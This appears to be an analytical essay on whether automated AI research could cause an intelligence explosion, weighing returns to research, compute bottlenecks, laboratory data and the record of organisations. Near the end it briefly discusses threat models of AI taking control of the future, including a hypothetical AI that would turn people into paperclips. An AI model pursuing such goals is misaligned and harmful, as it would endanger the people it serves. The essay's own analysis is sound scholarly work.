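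Farming and industry, the exceptions in Hanson's account, sped up the growth of the whole economy. An organisation might start another change like these by finding a much better way to do research. But farming and industry spread because people copied them, and growth sped up for everyone who adopted them.

The supply of people determines how fast human research as a whole advances. When growth is steady, productivity grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. If population returned permanently to its 1968 growth rate of 2.1 per cent a year, and the same share of people did research, an r between 0.29 and 0.40 would mean productivity growth of about 0.6 to 0.8 per cent a year. At that rate, productivity would double roughly once a century.

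## Whether software escapes the limits that hold organisations back

If an AI system could do research, its developer could add researchers without waiting for the population to grow, by running another copy on any spare computer. Each copy would start work fully trained. Writers who expect AI to go further than organisations also point to its speed, the ease of editing it, better communication and shared goals among copies, and the option of buying more hardware. Developers already have some of these advantages, but others are guesses about future systems.

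### Copying and adding hardware

Copying is the best established way in which software escapes these limits. What a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer can run the same weights as many times as its computers allow. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out that new copies can begin with identical weights and background information, without years of education. An organisation can spend decades training someone and still not reproduce its best engineer. Trammell also expects that AIs doing research would not leave to found a competitor, as human researchers do.

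But copies make the same mistakes, so combining their answers doesn't correct them, just as averaging guesses that are all 20 grams too low doesn't remove the error. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He thinks AI teams will eventually be more varied than human ones because developers can train copies differently, but says today's AI teams are much less varied, which severely limits them.

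The case for hardware rests on how slowly human research grows. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put growth in the world's research effort at under 5 per cent a year, and growth in the total cognitive labour of AI systems at more than 500 times that rate. The second figure is rough because it combines more capable models, more efficient models and extra chips into a single quantity, but the gap is large however it is measured. They estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

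Suppose AI supplies 1 per cent of all research effort and its contribution grows tenfold a year, while human effort grows by 5 per cent a year. After two years AI supplies about half of the total. After three years it supplies nine-tenths, and the total has risen elevenfold, whereas human effort alone would have grown by 16 per cent.

But an AI company makes neither its chips nor the electricity they run on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A company that needs more chips every year depends on outside progress, much as Engelbart's laboratory did. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which the hardware stays fixed.

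Even on fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers can grow. In the model by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, it is

number of copies = efficiency × computing power ÷ cost of one copy

where the cost is the computing power that one copy would need at an efficiency of 1. If the researchers double the efficiency of the software, they double their own number without hiring anybody. The chip industry lacked this advantage, which is why it did not explode despite an r of about 5. An AI system that did all its own research would have it, and no organisation of people can. Copying programs and making them more efficient are routine today. Whether the copies can do all the research is still conjecture.

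### Speed, editing, communication and goals

Present models can write a page of code faster than a person could type it, so software already thinks faster than people at some tasks. But research also involves waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. Trammell observes that some of their calculations need the results of earlier ones. More computers allow more experiments to run at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

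Forethought says training time is one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, since each new generation of AI could take months to train. If training takes three months, a laboratory gets through at most four generations a year, even if its researchers think infinitely fast. That is much quicker than waiting thirty years for more capable people to grow up, but not obviously quicker than a well-run firm can reorganise itself. Developers who halve the computing power that a training run needs can shorten the delay by training an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. They can also get round the delay by improving a finished model with further training or better tools.

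Direct editing would remove the limit Yudkowsky stressed, which is that a company cannot change how its employees' brains work. AI developers change how their models learn all the time, and AI has begun to help. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, which found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. This is the same kind of feedback loop as the software company's issue tracker, and so far it is about as weak.

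Editing an AI model is also a crude process. Developers change the training data or the training method and then test the resulting model. They can't edit the weights directly to give it better judgement about which experiments to run. A system that understands its own workings well enough to redesign them remains hypothetical.

Copies of an AI system can exchange code and experimental records and use them immediately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed "agent teams" in which many AI agents coordinate on one project. Trammell expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large but finite one-off jump in how many can usefully work together.

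In the earlier example of a laboratory where every pair of people had to keep each other informed, total research time was greatest with 200 people. If copies needed only a hundredth of the time to do this, the best number would be 20,000, and adding more would still reduce the total. A single mind that held everything a field knows would not need to send messages, but nobody has built one.

Shared goals are the least certain advantage. Copies of a model have no careers to protect, so they lack the motive that managers may have had for dropping prediction markets. But copies with the same weights can still have different aims, because they receive different instructions. An agent told to save memory and another told to save time may keep undoing each other's work.

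### Why more researchers may not be enough

Most models of an AI explosion assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell thinks this implausible, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory won't be twice as productive in ten minutes, however many engineers arrive with today's tools, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

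At any moment, then, there is a limit to how much research effort a project can absorb. Trammell gives the name "parallelization technology" to whatever raises this limit, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once. Three things could happen after AI takes over research:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecast of an explosion stands.
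- If it lags behind the workforce but improves faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, research may speed up without continuing to accelerate.

Trammell expects that automating research will probably still cause an explosion, but says that hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, and recording when extra agents begin to duplicate work. The experiments on groups of students tested much the same thing in people, and two or three students were enough for several of the problems.

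Running many copies may also fail to make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the usual models treat enough weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this as hard to believe as Alexander found the idea of eight-year-olds beating a grandmaster.

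Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

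### Returns to software research

Efficiency feeds back into research effort, but r still determines whether the loop accelerates. Forethought's formula, A = E^r, implies that capability grows r times as fast as cumulative research. If research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, so

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

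Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate uses this ratio. Leaving aside hardware improvements, the computing power that models need to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. Because that figure comes from the prices of a few models over a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on model training, which lowered it to about 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Converting both into continuous growth rates gives a ratio of 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

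Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho published theirs in 2024, using the history of chess programs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote the Forethought paper that this report's model comes from. Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote Forethought's later paper on how fast and how big an explosion would be. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision.

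| Software | Estimate by | r | Range | Each doubling takes, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 times as long |
| Several kinds | Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | 0.59 to 1 times as long |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 times as long |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 times as long |
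| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 times as long |
| AI on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 times as long |

The last column uses the central estimate where there is one and assumes that the software does all its own research with nothing else holding it back.

These values are well above the 0.29 to 0.40 for the American economy, so research seems to yield higher returns in software. But most of the ranges include values both below and above 1. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the one before, and progress would soon become very slow, while at the top each would take about two-thirds as long.

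Much of the uncertainty comes from how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year. They assume that research effort triples each year, which gives an r of about 0.4 at the slowest rate and about 2.1 at the fastest.

All these figures come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may make them a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones. Some new methods may pay off only when developers have more computing power to use them with. An extreme version of this is

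capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms make better models. Once A reaches T, they make no difference until the hardware grows.

A more hopeful explanation is that developers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected ever more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

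Tadepalli's estimate for capability is higher but even less precise. It relies on the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI automate 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. This assumes that research tasks vary in length as METR's 96 test tasks do, and that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. These returns too must exceed 1 for an explosion.

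Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from these ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the choice of ranges. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of cases. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

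### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

None of these figures allow for experiments that need more computing power than a laboratory has. AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so even an unlimited supply of good ideas is of little use without computers to test them on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of this objection, which is that if research needs both thinking and experiments, an acceleration driven by software could last only until the experiments ran short. Epoch added that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly each depends on the other.

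Economists measure how easily thinking can replace computing power by the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose the two start out equally important. At an elasticity of 2, ten times as much thinking with the same computers raises research output about 4.3-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 30-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much thinking raises output only 1.8-fold, and no amount of thinking could more than double it. The threshold between these cases is an elasticity of 1. Whitfill and Wu conclude that below this threshold, a software explosion could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed staff of human researchers would cause one too, which they consider fairly implausible.

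They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so if the two are good substitutes, the companies should have used far more computing power per researcher. When wages double relative to the price of computing power, computing power per researcher should rise by a factor of 2 to the power of the elasticity.

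The result depends on how one counts experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that doubling wages relative to the price of computing power raises computing power per researcher about sixfold. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

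Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the wage data include a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used in training. The exact fraction would not matter if it stayed the same, but a large change over time could distort both estimates. Calculating the price of computing power differently also lowers the optimistic estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but under their own theory, a software explosion is plausible only if the estimate reaches the threshold.

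Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would make an explosion much harder. In an online comment, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024. If each one's share of spending reflects its contribution, thinking accounts for about 41 per cent of research. Cumulative research then grows at a rate proportional to A^0.41 instead of A, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1/0.41, or about 2.4. Every central estimate in the table is lower than that, though three of the ranges extend well above it.

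Small changes in assumptions make a large difference to the result. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, an online post, includes an earlier calculation in which doubling the labour speeds up progress 2.3-fold. This assumes that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow progress 2.5-fold. If the cut slowed progress threefold instead, the speed-up would fall to 1.56-fold.

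People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers could design smaller experiments or waste fewer of them. If they can learn from models a thousandth of the size of the best ones, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. But this would relieve the bottleneck for long only if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests. More efficient algorithms help less than they seem to because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, they reduce the computing each experiment needs but raise the standard for the best models in the same proportion.

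A single elasticity may also not hold for every amount of computing power. A company with an abacus and thousands of excellent researchers might have calculated from a low elasticity that modern chips would speed up its progress only a few times over, which would have been a serious underestimate. But Whitfill suggests that the elasticity might instead start above 1 and fall, in which case an explosion would begin and then fizzle out.

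A company could also buy more computers with the money its AI earns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled an economy in which discoveries in one field help others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if AI took over tasks fast enough. This explosion would involve the whole economy, including factories and chip makers, so the result doesn't show that better software alone could cause an explosion on the computers we already have.

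### Evidence from AI laboratories

Software already does part of the research at AI laboratories, so they should be the first organisations to show whether its advantages matter. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research AI does. Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's work on models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

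The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. In practice Claude also helps with the rest, but the work people still do limits the gain.

Code shows the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company says that human review of the code has become the constraint. Suppose review once took a tenth of the time on a project and everything else is now eight times as fast. The project now takes about a fifth as long, but review accounts for nearly half of that time, so speeding up the rest further would achieve less and less. The Decoder reports that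 Anthropic sees itself on a path where 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while still setting the direction. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by an outside commentator, similarly predicts that each leading laboratory will soon have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. But much of those workers' output may end up waiting for review.

Elsewhere, too, the amount of code has grown faster than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Lines of code are therefore a poor measure of progress, though some of the extra code may still prove useful.

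In research, AI models generally beat people on well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging, according to company reports cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

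An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that engineering skill isn't enough for open-ended research.

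If AI mainly improves what is easy to check, it may cause only a spurt of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program with two processes that each use half of its compute. If AI reduces the compute for one process to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Similarly, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks applies to software as well, at least until AI can improve every part that matters.

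Laboratories are adding staff and computers, so faster progress alone would not show that AI was improving the process of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a better test, called recursive gain. A system passes if it helps to build a successor that can make the next improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same resources. A laboratory that doubles its output by doubling its computers shows no recursive gain. Self-improvement is recursive only if such gains continue from one system to the next.

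Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback is. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. An acceleration can sustain itself if

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1 and estimated that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, which makes the third term 6.5. The middle term therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

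Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey, engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no advantage in February 2025, that is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise in productivity.

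Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure overstates the gain, and a 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. Another survey of technical workers, by METR, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent. Research also depends on more than people's productivity, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller still.

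However, an average over the whole period may hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues believe each point is worth more than it used to be, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests its researchers find AI much more useful than before, though a share above 1 per cent cannot grow 100-fold again.

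In a note on the results (METR, 2026), two members of the team say the most uncertain link is how much improving a model's capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. They list many possible bottlenecks but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

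## What the absence of an organisational explosion implies for AI

The evidence from AI laboratories is too recent to settle whether AI could undergo an intelligence explosion. Organisations have been trying to improve themselves for centuries, but how much their record should change someone's mind about AI depends on why they expected an AI explosion.

### Three hypotheses

- **G, for general:** superhuman capability is enough by itself. Any system that is better than people at designing systems of its own kind will explode, whatever it is made of.
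- **S, for software:** an explosion needs features that software has and organisations lack, such as cheap copying. AI could explode, but organisations could not.
- **N, for nothing:** no system explodes, including AI, because returns to research are too low or bottlenecks too severe.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone initially gives G a probability of 0.30 and S and N 0.35 each. She then estimates how likely it is, under each hypothesis, that no organisation would have exploded by now. If G is true, she thinks the chance is only 0.05, because organisations have outperformed individuals for a long time. If S is true, she puts it at 0.95, which leaves a small chance that some organisation would have found a substitute for what software has. If N is true, the chance is 1. She then applies Bayes's theorem, multiplying each initial probability by the matching chance and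 dividing by the sum of the three products.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of no organisational explosion | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: capability is enough | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| S: software only | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.333 | 0.48 |
| N: nothing explodes | 0.35 | 1 | 0.350 | 0.50 |

G falls sharply, and S and N both rise. Her belief that AI could explode (G plus S) falls from 0.65 to 0.50, entirely because of the drop in G.

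If someone who never believed G starts with S and N at 0.5 each, he ends with S at 0.49 and N at 0.51. The argument that AI will not explode because companies haven't should therefore shift his probabilities by only about one percentage point.

The record is much stronger evidence about what would cause an AI explosion than about whether one will happen. Before the update, she would have given a 54 per cent chance (0.35 ÷ 0.65) that the cause, if AI did explode, was specific to software. Afterwards she gives it 96 per cent.

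Evidence about *why* organisations haven't exploded could help us distinguish S from N. Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* argues that nobody expects one city to discover a deep theory of cities and leap ahead of the rest, because cities work well by getting many details right, and each change has drawbacks to weigh against its benefits. Hanson is sceptical of a sudden leap in the design of artificial minds for similar reasons. If the need to get many details right also holds organisations back, that favours N, since software has details too. Evidence twice as likely under N as under S would move her probabilities to about 0.32 for S and 0.67 for N, a far bigger shift between the two than the bare record produces.

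### Whether organisations were capable enough

The 0.05 figure assumes that organisations have had the kind of capability G requires. They clearly have some of it, but groups outthink their members mainly on work that can be divided into parts.

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues that corporate strategy is more like the board game Go than like aircraft design. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't have played much better than that player. He thinks companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive.

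A commenter on AI Impacts' page about human groups proposes a stricter test. A system is "instrumentally efficient" relative to you if you cannot find a better route to its goals than the one it takes. Modern chess programs pass this test against a grandmaster, who should assume that a surprising move is a good one. Companies fail it, because their share prices often jump when they drop a policy that many traders already knew was a mistake. Someone replied on the same page that efficiency is relative, so a system can be efficient compared with some rivals but not others.

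Redesigning an organisation involves much strategy, so this is a serious objection to the 0.05. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that organisations have or haven't been capable enough in the sense that matters. The chance of seeing no explosion under G rises to 0.525 (half of 0.05 plus half of 1). Her probability for G then falls only to 0.19, and her probability that AI could undergo an explosion falls to 0.58. The conclusion about causes also weakens, because the chance that an AI explosion would have a cause specific to software is now 0.68 instead of 0.96.

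Anyone who defends G this way must apply the same standard to AI. If beating individuals at most design work is not enough, then an AI that writes excellent code but chooses poor research questions is not capable enough either.

### How many trials there have been

Records exist for more than 25,000 listed companies in North America alone, but these companies are nowhere near 25,000 independent trials, because they hire from the same universities and buy the same machines. Unlike Engelbart's laboratory, most have never seriously tried to improve how they improve, so their failure to explode is weak evidence about organisations that do try. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to an argument about the danger of AI, points out that the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company. If only organisations of that size had a chance of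 exploding, there have been very few trials.

Read literally, G allows no exceptions, so one organisation that was capable enough and didn't explode would refute it. The number of trials matters for a looser version, in which a capable organisation has some chance of exploding. If the chance of no explosion in ten independent trials is 5 per cent, each trial has about a 26 per cent chance of producing one. If there were really only three trials with those odds, the chance of no explosion is 41 per cent, and observing none lowers the probability of G from 0.30 to 0.15.

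The lack of an organisational explosion so far is evidence against fast explosions, but much weaker evidence against slow ones. Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that feedback loops can run at very different speeds, and that finding one does not show that anything is about to explode. Equally, seeing no explosion does not show that no feedback loop is strong enough to produce one eventually. Suppose an organisation founded in 1900 took a century to double its capability for the first time, and had a returns parameter r of 2, well above the threshold for acceleration. By 2026 it would be about two and a half times as capable as when it began, and nobody would notice anything odd, but the formula predicts that it would explode in about 2241. No such organisation is known, and r would have to stay at 2 for centuries.

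### Whether organisations would have done it already

One participant in the online discussions argued that if an organisation could easily become much more powerful, and wanted to, it would have done so already. The lack of an explosion so far is therefore a reason not to expect a sudden jump from organisations unless something changes. The participant thought that being entirely digital would be such a change, because it makes a system easier to modify, but that an organisation could benefit only if somebody first turned its members into software.

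The argument assumes that organisations take the gains within their reach, and often they don't. The textile firms near Mumbai had left large gains untouched, and most companies that tried internal prediction markets gave them up. But an explosion would be worth far more than these improvements, and it would take only one ambitious organisation among thousands to start one. So the argument works fairly well against an easy explosion using methods that have been available for decades, but has little force against one that is hard or that depends on something new, such as a drug that nobody has invented yet.

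It also has little force against AI, since AI systems have only recently been able to do any research at all. Another participant disagreed, saying we shouldn't expect machines to improve suddenly either. Digital technology has been replacing human systems one at a time for decades, with computer storage taking over from memory and cameras from the eye, and the improvement has been gradual throughout.

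Progress has been gradual so far, but it may not stay gradual through the last steps of automating research. While people still do part of the research, their part limits the pace, however fast the rest becomes. We would therefore expect gradual progress until research is fully automated, whether or not an explosion follows.

### A threshold above every organisation

A defender of G could say that an explosion begins only above some level of capability, and that no organisation has reached it. The cascade factor k makes this plausible, because a cascade dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi's pile could not sustain a chain reaction at layer 50 but could at layer 57, so it would have been a mistake to conclude at layer 50 that uranium piles are always safe.

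If the threshold is above every organisation so far, G predicts the same record as N, so the record can't count against G. But we don't know where the threshold is, and the absence of an explosion rules out the levels organisations have already reached. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the first ten doublings of capability above a single person, and that the best organisations have covered the first six. Under G there is then a 40 per cent chance of seeing no explosion. The probability of G falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and if G is true, the threshold is somewhere above 64 times the capability of a person.

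*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes the standard argument as starting with an AI only "slightly better than us at AI design". If the threshold for an explosion is above every existing organisation, a slight advantage over the AI's makers is not enough, and the argument cannot start there. Another commenter on the AI Impacts page suggested three standards for AI that are closer to what such a threshold would require: a large scientific institute, a nation state, and all the science of the past hundred years.

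Grace gives a reason to take the higher standards seriously. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have discovered and shared, and from being able to coordinate with them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived. By her reasoning, an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would contribute a lot to one research project but change the rest of the world's research little.

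She allows for an exception. Suppose mathematical problems are ranked by difficulty, and several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10, so society as a whole can't either. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet on this measure it has overtaken the whole of humanity. If designing minds is like this, the threshold could be just above the cleverest person's ability, and no organisation could reach it by adding staff.

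Yudkowsky thinks a modest change in individual minds may have made an enormous difference in human evolution. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together cannot do what one human can. He calls this a light suggestion, because several million years separate the two species and the difference could be the sum of many changes. Grace is more doubtful, because some of what sets humans apart may be better communication, which would matter less for AI, and because there is no particular reason to expect AI researchers to find the same insight at the same stage.

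Either way, someone who defends G with a threshold has to explain how AI would get past a level that organisations can't. Yudkowsky's example is a slowly improving AI that suddenly obtains thousands of times more computing power, as a nuclear pile becomes critical when somebody adds uranium. An organisation can't expand this suddenly, because its new members have to be trained and then talk to one another. The explanation therefore depends on features of software, so the defender of G usually ends up defending a version of S.

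### The charge of special pleading

Believers in an AI explosion have moved from a general argument to one about software. This may look suspicious, because when a rule fails in the only case anyone can check, people can always find some difference between that case and the next.

Grace takes the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity, replaces "AI" with "corporation", and finds that most of it still sounds plausible. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, and a powerful enough one might take control of the future, perhaps through an intelligence explosion. Yet hardly anyone thinks corporations will end the world. One can reply that the people in corporations restrain them, or that corporations aren't clever or coherent enough. But then, she says, the original argument has to include these points, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

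Yudkowsky makes the opposite accusation. He lists ways an AI might differ from a company, and says that anyone who accepts that these differences matter but still draws conclusions about AI from companies is playing "reference class tennis", where each side picks whichever past cases suit it.

Some of the differences on his list affect how dangerous an AI is but have nothing to do with an explosion. For example, an AI might want to turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips, whereas a company's staff would probably refuse. Four others affect whether one improvement leads to the next: an AI could rewrite its own basic procedures, think much faster, run as one very large mind instead of many small ones, and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

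An example shows how much naming a difference late can distort someone's confidence. Suppose a second person also starts out 65 per cent confident that AI could explode, but only because he finds Good's argument convincing. If asked in advance, he would have put 0.55 on G and 0.10 on S. After the update, G falls to 0.06, S rises to 0.20 and N to 0.74, so his confidence that AI could explode should fall from 65 to 26 per cent. If he instead says that he meant software all along and stays at 65, that is special pleading. The woman in the first example may stop at 50 because she had separate reasons for S.

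It is hard to prove what one would have said in advance. Good remarked in the 1960s that slow speech handicaps committees, and Yudkowsky stressed in 2008 that rewriting a brain differs from reorganising a team, before organisations came up in the 2012 discussion. But everybody already knew that no company had undergone an intelligence explosion, so the early dates are only a partial defence against the charge of hindsight.

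There is better evidence that the difference matters, which doesn't rely on the absence of an organisational explosion that the difference is supposed to explain. Copying would give software a feedback loop like the one between people and ideas, which economists proposed to explain human growth, without AI in mind. World growth fell below its earlier trend once falling birth rates broke that loop, but the ancient data are poor, so this is moderate support at best. The estimates of r for software are also independent of the record of companies, and most of their central values are well above those for the American economy.

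Other evidence supports S less well. If firms are held back because they can't copy skill, firms that copy well should improve faster. Intel's exact copying is a mixed example, because it also slowed later changes. One company proves little, but anyone who believes S should want more cases like it, including ones that might count against S.

### Which arguments for an AI explosion survive

| Argument for an AI explosion | Does the organisational record count against it? |
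|---|---|
| An AI better than its makers at design will keep designing better ones | Yes, unless organisations were never capable enough |
| A system that feeds its gains back into itself must either stall or explode | Yes, because organisations have done neither |
| Developers can copy an AI researcher at once | No |
| An AI can think many times faster than a person | No |
| One very large mind can do what many small ones can't | No |
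| Measured returns to software research are high enough | No |

The first argument, Good's, fails in its original form. It relies only on the machine being cleverer than its makers, and organisations have been better than individuals at much of the relevant work without undergoing an intelligence explosion.

The second argument comes from Yudkowsky. He claimed that when a system's output becomes its own input, improvement should either fade or accelerate sharply, because steady improvement would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. Yet firms and research communities do feed some of their gains back into their own work, and productivity in the rich countries grew at a steady percentage rate for much of a century. He would answer that human brains stayed the same throughout, so the gains never improved the part that does the thinking. That may be right, but then his argument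 applies only to systems that can improve that part, and it belongs with S.

The absence of an organisational explosion doesn't undermine arguments for an AI explosion that rest on copying and speed, because organisations have never had either. Yudkowsky once summarised his case in slogans, and in one he asked what happens if computing power doubles every eighteen months and computers are doing the research. We can't answer that from the history of companies. The same goes for his slogan about an AI with a thousand times more hardware, because a company that hires more people still can't enlarge anyone's brain.

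An argument that survives this test may still be wrong. The gains from copying and speed may still be limited by how many researchers a project can absorb and how quickly experiments finish. The argument from measured returns is the easiest to check because it gives a number, but most estimates so far are consistent with values on either side of the threshold.

Even a successful argument of this kind may prove less than people hope or fear. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves and that fully automating AI research could make their capabilities grow very rapidly, but denies that this would lead to superintelligence in every domain. An AI laboratory run by software might become excellent at what it can measure and remain poor at the rest.
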